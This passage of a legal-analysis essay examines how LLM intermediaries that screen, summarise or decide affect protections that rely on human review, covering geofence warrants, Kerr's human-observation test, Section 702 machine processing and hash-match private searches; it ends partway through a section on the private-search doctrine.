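# Legal safeguards that depend on human review, and what happens when an AI does the reviewing

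## Why the law relies on a human who sees or decides

Many legal protections depend on human review. A police search ordinarily begins when an officer looks at something private. A judge has to weigh the officer's reasons before issuing a warrant, and a doctor has to approve a treatment or an insurer's refusal to pay for it. European data protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. Legislators and courts wrote most of these rules when only a human could read a file and judge it.

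A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. LLMs can now read documents, summarise them, answer questions about them and draft decisions. An LLM intermediary is a model that does this work between the raw file and the person legally responsible for reviewing it. That person is the reviewer of record, whom the law treats as having done the review because their name or signature is on it.

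### Rules about seeing and rules about deciding

A rule about seeing starts or stops applying when a human looks at information. The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is a ruling on police access to phone-location data. It repeats an old example in which an officer opens a front door a crack and sees only the hallway rug. The officer has still searched the house, even though the rug is unimportant.

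A rule about who decides is met only if a person makes or approves the decision. Suppose a bank in the European Union lets software reject a loan application and no employee considers the case. The applicant's complaint is that no person made the decision, not that the bank learned a secret, since the applicant filled in the form for the bank to read.

When an AI does the reviewing, people can lose legal protections that no legislature has repealed. Some protections apply only once a person sees the information. A police force that runs a model over a million emails benefits if the model does not count as a reader, because the protection then never starts. Other protections require a person to make the decision. An insurer whose doctor clicks to approve a model's refusals benefits if the click counts as a decision, because the insurer then appears to have met the requirement.

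### Three bodies of law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), courts find a search where officials physically intrude on a protected area to get information, or where they violate an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime generally needs a warrant from a judge or magistrate who is independent of the investigation. The warrant requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence will be found in the place, and must describe the search with particularity. So the Amendment has a rule about seeing, which determines whether a search happened, and a rule about deciding, which generally requires a neutral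 magistrate's approval. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained up to two hours of location data for phones near a robbed credit union, but left the validity of the warrant to the lower court.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the Union. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. An organisation that relies on consent or contract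 must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The right therefore depends on what "solely" means. The UK text, as given on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Automated processing and significant decisions*, now defines it as the absence of meaningful human involvement.

Article 22 may yet change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a common position on the package, and that three-way talks could begin only after the European Parliament settled its own.

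Clinical sign-off is the approval that a licensed professional must give before a medical decision takes effect. A physician who orders a drug or an operation is responsible for it, regardless of any advice they received. Many US states and the federal Medicare programme also require a physician or other qualified clinician to review a request for care before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of clinical software that makes recommendations but carries a notice that it only presents information for the physician to consider. Under this design, the physician keeps authority over the final decision, and with it the moral and legal responsibility.

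### What the human was there to supply

Lawmakers who require a human seldom say why. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. They list nine roles the human might serve, some of which, such as preserving jobs in a profession, are unrelated to the quality of decisions. Five purposes matter most for legal review.

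The magistrate is the clearest example of independent judgment. Police officers want to solve the crime, so the warrant rule has someone with no stake in the outcome decide whether a search is justified. Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Chatrie* describes a warrant that let officers choose which phones to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. They first asked for further data on all nineteen phones in the area, and by Jackson's account they narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

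In ordinary administration, independent judgment mostly means catching mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud, charge them and begin garnishing their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what a reviewer adds, and 44 per cent is a high error rate even with human review. The state nevertheless settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination.

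Discretion is the power to depart from the usual answer when the case is unusual. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may reasonably assume that the patient will accept a blood transfusion. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one, a physician who knows this can adjust the estimate. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that if reviewers tailor every decision, similar cases are no longer treated alike, and that a reviewer can worsen a good recommendation as easily as correct a bad one.

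A signature also gives the public someone to hold responsible. By the same account, this is fair if the signer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the signer becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs blame for a system they could not control. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the destroyer's captain with homicide. The crew was using a new navigation system, and the type showing which station had control of the steering was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on how human oversight fails, finds a similar danger in UK and EU law. It argues that legal frameworks focus on certain ways of including a human, that failures often lie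 outside that human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly instead of producing scapegoats.

Human review also gives a person facing a serious decision a hearing, where they can put their side to someone who can understand it and answer with reasons. MIDAS was a poor substitute because it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and went ahead when no reply came. Some European scholars go further and argue that a machine's decision about a person is degrading in itself because it treats them as a bundle of data, though others find this view old-fashioned. It is easier to defend the weaker view that a human reviewer is valuable so far as they consider the person's circumstances and let them contest the result. The difference matters a good deal once a model can converse and give reasons, because on the weaker view such a model might eventually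 provide a hearing, while the stronger view rules that out.

Human attention is also scarce, and that limited what institutions could do even without a statute. The Supreme Court has observed that before digital tracking, following a suspect for long was difficult and costly, so police rarely did it, and people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every movement. With stored phone data, an officer can easily reconstruct those movements. Google received 982 warrants for data on phones near a crime scene in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a legislator might use human slowness deliberately, for instance by requiring a person to approve each trade in a high-speed market. More accurate models do not restore the limit on surveillance, because even a flawless LLM would let an agency read everybody's file.

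### Where an AI can stand in the chain

An AI can screen a large body of material and pass on only the items that fit a description. The Congressional Research Service notes that one seller of licence-plate cameras tells police they can search its images with phrases like "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". The officer sees the matches and never opens the rest. The legal question is whether anyone has searched the images that only the machine examined. The law professor Orin Kerr, in an abstract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), proposes measuring the search by what the scan exposes to human observation. If an AI screens benefit claims, another question is whether leaving out a claim is itself a decision about the claimant.

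An AI summariser reads the whole file and gives the human a shorter text, so the human knows something about every page without having looked at any of them. If a rule depends on whether a human saw the file, a court would have to decide whether reading the summary counts as looking at the file, and at how much of it. If the rule depends on whether a human decided the case, the court would have to decide whether someone who knows the case only through the summary has considered it. US legislation gives little help. One federal definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a summary is not obviously any of those.

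An AI may recommend an outcome or draft a decision for a human to sign. The human still has the final say, but the decision may not really be theirs. The paperwork looks the same whether the signer examined the case and agreed or rubber-stamped the output, meaning they approved it without examining the case.

An AI acts as the reviewer when it makes a decision, or approves someone else's, and no human considers the individual case. A court or legislature then has to settle whether a word like "magistrate" or "physician" can ever cover a machine and, if it can, who is responsible for the machine's errors.

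One product can fill several of these positions at once, and summarising is hard to separate from recommending. For example, a summary that opens with the weak points of a claim in effect recommends refusing it.

### An invented case: the 300-page file

In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability benefit with a 300-page file of medical records, employers' letters and forms. An LLM reads the file and writes a one-page summary that recommends refusal. An official reads the summary and approves the refusal two minutes after opening the case. The refusal letter goes out under the official's name.

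An official would need ten hours to read a 300-page file at two minutes a page. An official who spends only two minutes on each case can clear thirty an hour, and once the agency knows this, it may well staff the office on that basis.

Suppose the one-page summary counts missed assessments against the woman but omits the neurologist's letter on page 212 that explains why she missed them. The official has full legal power to overrule the model but sees no reason to do so, and is still answerable for the refusal. Even if the summary is complete and the refusal is correct, no person has weighed what the woman sent in, and if she asks why she was refused, the official can only repeat the model's reasons.

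The same 300 pages could lead to a different dispute in another setting. If police had copied them from the woman's laptop and run the same model, the question would be whether the police had seen all 300 pages when an officer had read only the model's one-page summary. At a health insurer, a doctor would sign, and the woman's lawyer would ask what medical judgment the doctor exercised in two minutes.

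## Is it a search if only a machine reads the data?

When police copy a laptop, run a model over everything on it and read only the model's one-page summary, a court has to decide how much of the laptop they searched. Orin Kerr explains in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that the Amendment provides no oversight where there was no search, ordinarily requires a warrant for a small search, and prohibits a limitless search altogether. One scan of a billion records could fall into any of these categories, depending on whether the court looks at the records the computer went through, the instructions someone gave it, or the results it returned.

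Kerr favours the human-observation test, under which a scan is a search only to the extent that it exposes information to a person. If he is right, a government could run every message in the country through a computer and would have searched only what an official could learn from the results.

### Kerr's argument

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in *Chatrie*, Kerr recalls that when the Fourth Amendment was new, searching a house meant going in and rifling through things. By the middle of the twentieth century the Court had a firm rule that any unlicensed physical intrusion, even by a fraction of an inch, was a search. Hidden microphones and wiretaps then let officers learn the same things from outside. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about recorded calls from a phone booth, the Court extended the Amendment to intrusions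 on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Kerr reads that phrase narrowly, as covering the technological equivalents of physically entering a house or opening someone's papers, and thinks judges should not treat it as an invitation to philosophise about privacy.

Kerr treats a person learning something from a database as the equivalent of looking inside it. He compares a digital filter to a key. Someone who tries a key in a lock it doesn't fit has not seen the room behind the door. Similarly, when a filter finds no match in a record and moves on, nobody has learned what the record contains. He also cites two Supreme Court precedents, one on a chemical test for drugs and one on a drug-sniffing dog. If the test is negative or the dog does not react, the officer learns nothing of special interest.

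The size of the database therefore doesn't matter. Google kept all its users' location records together, so finding the phones near a bank meant checking every user's records. If Google had filed the records by city, the computer would have checked far fewer and the police would have received the same list. Kerr thinks constitutional limits on the police should not depend on how a company arranges its files. He is criticizing a 2024 decision, *United States v. Smith*, in which the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court treated warrants of this kind as general warrants, open-ended warrants that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

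The raw output is also a poor measure of whether a search occurred, because an officer who finds nothing has still searched. Kerr quotes Justice Scalia's remark that a search is a search even if it discloses only the bottom of a turntable. That leaves the filter setting, which someone chooses before the scan runs and which determines what the results can reveal. An earlier abstract, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025), applies this test to each piece of data separately, so a piece that passes through the filter is searched only if the filter would expose it.

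The drug cases give this argument less support than they seem to, because the chemical test and the dog can reveal only whether illegal drugs are present, and nobody has a right to hide illegal drugs from the police. A filter for location, illness or political opinion looks for things that people may lawfully keep private. For such filters, the claim that non-matching records remain unsearched has to rest only on the fact that no human sees them.

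Kerr's position avoids an absurd result. If a computer's scan counted as a search of every record it passed over, carrying out an ordinary warrant for one customer's bank statements could mean searching all the bank's customers, since software has to find the right account among the others. Few warrants for digital records would then be valid.

### What an empty result can reveal

A filter's output exposes information expressly when it states it, and implicitly when a person who knows the filter can infer it from the output. When Google gave police data on nineteen phones near the credit union, the data expressly showed where those phones had been. It also implied that no other phone in Google's records had been inside the search area during the hour searched. That implication is trivial for a user on another continent, and Kerr's brief treats it as not being a search of that user.

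A narrower filter can make an empty result informative. If police ask whether one man's phone was at his home at three in the morning and the system finds no match, they learn that he was probably out. Similarly, a count of matches for the word "divorce" across a whole country's email reveals almost nothing about any particular marriage, but a count of zero in one couple's mailbox reveals something about theirs. This is why Kerr wants courts to interpret the output in light of the filter instead of taking it at face value.

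Reading the output this way requires knowing what the filter does. Anyone can say exactly which records match a keyword or fall inside a circle on a map. But an LLM may be instructed to "find people who seem angry enough to be dangerous", and the result then depends on how the model interprets each message. If a name is missing from the results, the officer can infer only that the model did not classify that person as a match. The officer can't say which words led to that result, or whether the model would give the same answer if run again.

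The abstract of Kerr's 2025 draft listed warrants for phones near a crime scene, searches for everyone who typed a phrase into a search engine, bulk records from phone towers, and devices that log internet addressing data. The published abstract replaces the last item with "artificial intelligence queries". *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, reports that Kerr exempts such queries from his analysis because the technology is a black box. Both accounts can be right if Kerr discusses AI queries in order to exclude them. His brief gives a reason to do so, since it defends a "mechanistic" scan and calls a digital filter "dumb", while an LLM that assesses the mood of a letter does more than check for a match.

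### Chatrie: what the Court decided

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed him approaching from a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but did not identify him. On 14 June officers obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were inside a defined area at a given time. The warrant, sent to Google, covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union.

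Google's Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about twenty metres. Google first gave the police an hour of anonymous data for the nineteen phones inside the circle. Officers narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for those phones, including outside the circle. It then gave the police the names, email addresses and phone numbers of three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

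The government argued that no search had taken place. It said that two hours of movements could not reveal much about a person's life, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. According to Kerr, the government also argued that police did not search anyone while the records were anonymous.

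Kerr agreed that there was probably no search but rejected the arguments about time and anonymity. A few hours can become a few days with no clear stopping point, he wrote, and police can easily link an anonymous account to a name. He reasoned instead that Chatrie had volunteered for the service and lacked the control over the records that a person has over the contents of a rented locker. If there was a search, Kerr thought it happened in the first two stages, when police received the location data, not in the last, when they received account details.

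On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. The majority relied mainly on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court held that obtaining seven days of phone-tower records was a search. Google's records were more precise and far more frequent, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The majority also thought that users reasonably regard their Google records as their own, like emails or photographs stored online.

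Part of the opinion supports Kerr's view that results do not determine whether something is a search. The government conceded that tracking a person into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Justice Kagan replied that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", because an officer cannot know in advance what will be found.

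Another part of the opinion fits Kerr's theory less well. Kerr looks at what a particular filter would expose, while the majority worried here that the government could reach into a record of all of a person's movements, much of which no officer would ever see. The majority said that choosing a few hours from that record was more of a convenience for the police than a limit on their power.

Justice Gorsuch went further. He asked whether the government had looked through Chatrie's property to find something, and said it had done so twice, once when it compelled Google to "rummage" through his data at the first stage and again when officers examined the results. On this view, a search can happen before any police officer sees the data, since the government cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by making a private company do the looking. He did not discuss whether software can look through property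 in this sense.

Justice Alito, in a passage that no other justice joined, came close to the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Google had sent the police a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its files, and that Chatrie did not own the facts about where he had been. He imagined that Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes and that the police had asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. Alito thought Chatrie could not object to this under the Fourth Amendment. An LLM that has read someone's diary could answer questions about it much as the proofreader could, so this reasoning would let police learn what is in private papers without searching them.

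### What Chatrie leaves open

Chatrie also argued that the warrant was a general warrant because Google had to scan records from millions of accounts to carry it out. The Supreme Court left this question to the appeals court, along with the other questions about the warrant, so the disagreement between Kerr and the Fifth Circuit over non-matching records is still unresolved.

Chatrie himself may not benefit from the ruling. Under the good-faith exception, courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant, even a defective one. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will apply to him. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Other companies still collect location data, and the same analysis gives the Starbucks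 app as an example. The analysis also notes that it is still unclear whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant, or how the ruling affects warrants to identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase.

The ruling's comparison with stored emails and documents may be its most important part for LLMs. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that the Court's reasoning prepares the way for constitutional protection of much of what people keep online. A statute already requires warrants for stored content. If the Constitution protects it too, agencies that want to run a model over people's mailboxes will have a strong incentive to argue that a scan is not a search if no person reads the data.

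### Privacy from people, or limits on power

Well before the *Chatrie* litigation, Kerr used human observation to distinguish searches from seizures. According to its abstract, reproduced by the pseudonymous privacy blogger Dissent (2010), his article *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* argues that copying data without anyone looking at it can be a seizure if it interrupts the possession or transmission of the data. An agency that copies a million mailboxes for later use may therefore have seized them even though no official has opened one. This covers some of what the human-observation test misses, but not cases where the government already holds the data lawfully, or where a company runs the model on its own servers and passes on only the answers.

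The law professor Matthew Tokson used a similar premise to argue for protecting people from the police. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), he argued that customers who expose information only to a company's automated equipment have not exposed it to anyone in the sense that matters for privacy, so the Fourth Amendment should still protect that information when the government asks the company for it. A court that accepts Kerr's claim that an unread scan reveals nothing to the police has reason to accept Tokson's claim about data that no one at the company has read.

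The Supreme Court rejected something like Tokson's view in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case about dialled phone numbers. The Court refused to treat automatic switching equipment differently from the human operators it had replaced. Kerr cites the case to show that police powers should not depend on how a company runs its network. Yet treating disclosure to a machine like disclosure to a person is awkward for a theory in which human observation determines whether a search occurred.

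Other critics base their objections on the power of the state. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, objected to motor-vehicle departments running facial recognition on every driver's photograph without suspicion. It called this "pre-search" because it prepares innocent people for later digital searches. Humans need to look at hardly any of those photographs, so little of this counts as a search under the human-observation test, but the government can now find any driver by their face whenever it chooses.

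Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2024), in *Digital Rummaging*, argues that courts ask the wrong questions when they focus on expectations of privacy and trespass. Ferguson would have them focus on the old principle against rummaging, and tests it on smart-home data and on police cameras that watch one place for months. Rummaging is an abuse of power because officials go through people's things in the hope of finding something. They still do this when they use a program, and a more capable program makes it easier.

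*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book in the Michigan Law Review, opens with Randal Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man on surveillance footage. He was accused of stealing purses in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A rule that considers only what the scan exposed does not address the wrong Reid suffered, which came from the false match and what the police did with it.

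These objections are strongest against standing systems that scan everyone without suspicion. They are weaker against a single scan for one robbery, when the police know where and at what hour it happened. If even that scan counted as rummaging through millions of lives, police could never use it, however narrow the results. Ferguson's principle needs a way to distinguish these two kinds of scan, and the filter setting is one obvious candidate.

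### A model that reads everyone's messages

Suppose a government lawfully holds the messages of 100 million people and has an LLM read them all. An official asks whether anyone is planning to bomb a stadium, and the model outputs "no". The official learns only that answer, which implies that none of the 100 million people is planning such an attack. Most of them would not mind the official knowing that about them. Under Kerr's test this is at most a very small search.

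A one-word answer can also be highly invasive, such as a "yes" when the official asks whether a particular senator is having an affair. Several short answers together can identify someone. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 27 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among 100 million (2 to the 27th power is about 134 million). Kerr rejects the idea that a series of steps can amount to a search when no single step is one, because he thinks judges could never say when the series had become a search. He could answer that any single question that reveals something about an identifiable person is already a search. On that view, almost every useful question about an individual would need legal justification, and only broad questions about the whole population would not.

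Next, the official asks for a ranked list of likely attackers. Say there are 100 real plotters in a population of about 100 million, and the model flags 99 of them along with one in every thousand innocent people. The list will contain 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. The human-observation test works well here, because the official sees every name on the list and a suspicion about each. It also gives some protection to people left off the list, since their absence shows that the model scored them below the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore part of the filter setting, and moving it makes the search larger or smaller.

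Finally, the official lets the system act. It freezes bank accounts and puts the people it flags on a no-fly list, and no person reads a message, a score or a name. Under a strict human-observation test, this is not a search. A defender of the test could reply that other rules cover the harm, since freezing an account is a seizure that people are entitled to challenge, but those rules do not address the system's reading of the messages. The test would also give an agency a reason to remove its staff from the process, because having a clerk check the list before the accounts were frozen would create a search.

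### Section 702: when does a machine make a query?

American foreign intelligence law has already faced a version of this problem. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This surveillance also "incidentally" captures Americans' communications, as explained in *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that campaigns for changes to the law.

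The law separates collecting messages from querying them. The government collects communications from internet cables or from providers such as Google, and may target only people it reasonably believes are foreigners outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for choosing targets and handling data, but not each target. The agencies' rules define a query as using one or more terms to retrieve information from what they have already collected.

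*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that an analyst generally needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, terms that are not too broad, and a recorded justification based on facts before looking at the data. These conditions matter because the database may already contain an American's emails to a foreign target. The note says the FBI has an especially bad record of complying with them. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York treated a query for an American's information as a separate event that must itself be reasonable under the Constitution. The surveillance court disagrees, holding that the procedures as a whole make these queries reasonable.

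In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) introduced a category of "processing" that does not count as querying. It covers "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the collected information. An action falls outside the category if it presents information for human inspection, or if a machine, without human inspection, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for purposes such as investigation. The court approved the change, reasoning that sorted data is inert until someone or something retrieves or uses it. In 2024 it approved a CIA system that automatically mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst chooses to use it in a query.

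The second exception covers the system that freezes accounts. The court worried that an algorithm could add an American to a no-fly list with no human involved, and said it makes no difference whether an analyst or an algorithm inspects the data. This goes beyond a strict human-observation test, because a machine's use of the data can trigger the rules even without human involvement.

The Texas note tries to keep a single test by replacing human observation with "observability". It argues that information inside an automated system is inert and becomes observable when it leaves the system in any form, including as a name on a no-fly list. This gives the sensible result but stretches the word. A person turned away at the airport gate has observed an effect, but the message that caused it may still be unread. The surveillance court's term "affirmative use" describes the same situation more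 plainly.

A person is supposed to take responsibility for a search when they type the query. The note argues that the court in effect requires a human to start each query, because today's AI would struggle to give a fact-based reason before it had access to the protected data. That obstacle looks weak, because an AI agent with an analyst's case file from outside the database could write the justification first and then run the query. If a human is to remain responsible, the rule has to say so directly instead of relying on a limitation of current AI.

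Having a person type the query also provides less protection than it used to. A traditional search compares the typed words with the words in each document. A search engine with an LLM converts both the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. According to the note, the classified tools probably work in a similar way, though the public versions of the relevant documents are heavily redacted.

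Suppose a system labels messages on arrival as "possible arms deal". An analyst later searches for "arms deals, March" and records a good reason. The analyst chose the search terms, but the results depend on which conversations the model labelled as being about arms, perhaps including an American's joke. A reviewer who checks the log sees a proper query and a proper reason, but not why the joke appeared. A warrant requirement for queries about Americans, one of the most popular proposals in Congress, would make a judge examine the analyst's reason but not the model's labelling.

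Congress let Section 702 lapse at midnight on 12 June 2026, for the first time since passing it in 2008, the Washington Examiner (2026) reported. Surveillance continued after the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), lawmakers and congressional aides said that the FISA court had authorised another year of surveillance in March, and the government may keep operating under those orders until they expire. After that, unless Congress renews Section 702, the government will have to use the older part of the Act, which requires an individual court order for each target in the United States. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

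### Does software "read" a phone call?

Private lawsuits raise a related question under wiretap law. California's Invasion of Privacy Act penalises anyone who, without the consent of all parties, reads or tries to learn the contents of a communication in transit. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies including Verizon sued Google over its AI product for call centres, alleging that it listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agent. Google answered that its software was merely a tool of the company the customer had called, like a tape recorder.

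In February 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. They did not have to allege that a Google employee had listened. For this claim, a company can intrude through software that it controls, even if it never uses the information the software collects. Kerr's test for the police would require more, because under it a search occurs only when information is exposed to a human.

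## Can a machine's look replace a human's in the private-search doctrine?

Technology companies use software to scan their customers' files and report some of what they find to the authorities. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a company that scans on its own initiative needs no warrant. A police officer who receives a report may then open a flagged file that no employee has opened. Under the private-search doctrine, police need no warrant to repeat a private party's search if they learn nothing more from it. American courts disagree about whether a software scan counts as a private party's search.

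The disputed cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires companies to report apparent material of this kind to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police.

### What the police may repeat

Newsom (2026), writing for the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart*, divides the doctrine into two principles. First, the Fourth Amendment does not apply to a private person's search, even an unreasonable one, unless that person acts for the government or an official takes part or knows about it. Second, officials who follow up a private search need no warrant as long as they stay within its scope.

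The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and found a tube containing plastic bags of white powder. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the package and tested a trace of the powder, which turned out to be cocaine. The Supreme Court allowed the agent to look inside again because it was a "virtual certainty" that the package held nothing else important, so the agent would learn only what the employees had already reported. The chemical test went further than the employees had, but the Court allowed it too because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

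In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of obscene films went to the wrong recipient. The people who opened the packages found suggestive drawings and explicit descriptions on the film boxes. They held a film up to the light but could not make out what it showed. FBI agents then took the films and watched them on a projector without a warrant. The Court held, without a majority opinion, that the agents had gone well beyond the private search. The descriptions gave the agents strong reason to think the films were obscene, but no private person had watched them.

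Lower courts have ruled on situations that fall between these two cases. The Eleventh Circuit lets officers examine an item more thoroughly than the private party did. In *United States v. Sparks* (2015), it allowed an agent to study closely a video that a private person had already watched, but not to watch another video that the person had never played. It gave officers more latitude in a 2009 case about thirteen boxes shrink-wrapped on one pallet under one shipping manifest. There, a private search of one box justified opening the other twelve, even though no private person had searched them.

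### How a hash match works

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. The common MD5 method produces a string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings. Exact copies of a photograph always produce the same string, and changing the photograph in any way produces a different string. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from the string.

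*United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), an opinion for the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court, describes a process at Google that starts with human review. Google trains certain reviewers on the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. When an employee comes across a suspicious file, a reviewer opens it and decides whether it appears to meet the definition. If it does, the reviewer marks it with a category, such as "B1" for a pubescent minor in an overt sex act, and Google stores the file's hash in a list.

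Later, another user uploads a file, and Google's software computes its hash and checks it against the list. If the hash is on the list, Google reports the file to NCMEC. Sometimes a reviewer opens the new file first, and sometimes Google skips that step because someone has supposedly seen the same image before. Google states in the report which files a person opened. NCMEC forwards the report to the police, and an officer has to decide whether to view the unopened files without a warrant.

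Hash-matching software doesn't judge what a picture shows. If someone put the hash of a cat photograph on the list, the software would report every copy of that photograph. The only judgment in the process is the reviewer's judgment of the original file. Some writers still treat hash matching as artificial intelligence. *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, Wallentine's column for a police-training company, introduces a hash match by saying that a computer using AI sometimes finds the evidence before the police do.

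A criminal can defeat an exact hash by resizing an image, so companies also use programs that give similar values to pictures that look alike. A match from such a program means that the new file resembles one a person has seen, which is a weaker basis than an exact match for saying that the police will learn nothing new.

### How the courts divided

The Fifth Circuit accepted a hash match as a private search in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), a case about Microsoft's system, and the Sixth Circuit did the same in *United States v. Miller* (2020). Both courts relied on the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024).

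Three more courts ruled in 2026. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a hash match in January, the Fourth Circuit rejected one in March, and the Eleventh Circuit accepted one in July.

In the Fourth Circuit's case, someone uploaded 156 files to Google Drive in September 2019. Software matched all of them to Google's list. A Google reviewer opened 31, and an NCMEC employee later opened the same 31. A detective in Virginia opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant. The investigation eventually led to Nico Lowers, who had moved to North Carolina.

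In the Eleventh Circuit's case, Google found four illegal files in Richard Brillhart's email accounts. Its employees confirmed three by looking at them, and a hash match identified the fourth. A police officer in Florida opened all four without a warrant. Yahoo had separately reported 241 images and videos from his Yahoo accounts, and its staff had looked at every one.

### Fingerprint or label

Courts that reject hash matches compare the hash to the description on the film boxes in *Walter*. Thacker prints a few hashes from Google's report, and they are meaningless strings of digits and letters. Thacker treats a digital file as a sealed envelope whose exact contents nobody can know without opening it. Police who have good reason to think a sealed container holds something illegal may seize it, but they still need a warrant to open it.

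Newsom answers that a label is something a person writes about a film, while a hash is computed from the same 1s and 0s that form the picture, so the hash "is the content". That overstates the connection, because a 32-character string can't be turned back into a photograph, as Newsom's own account of the one-way calculation makes clear. The comparison with a fingerprint is better, since a fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a stranger but identifies someone whose prints are already on file. Thacker is right that a hash is uninformative in isolation, but Google also tells the police that it matched an image a reviewer had put in a particular category.

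Suppose one of the recipients in *Walter* had once watched a film with the same title as one of those delivered, and had told the FBI what was in it. The title would have worked much like a hash, connecting an unopened item to one that somebody had seen. But anyone can put a film in the wrong box, whereas an exact hash is computed from the file itself. Much of the argument about fingerprints and labels is therefore about how reliable that connection is.

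### Breadth or depth

The Ninth Circuit stressed how much more an officer learns from looking at an image than from a report that it matched. In Lowers's case, the detective opened the files and described one image in detail in her warrant application, adding information that was not in Google's report.

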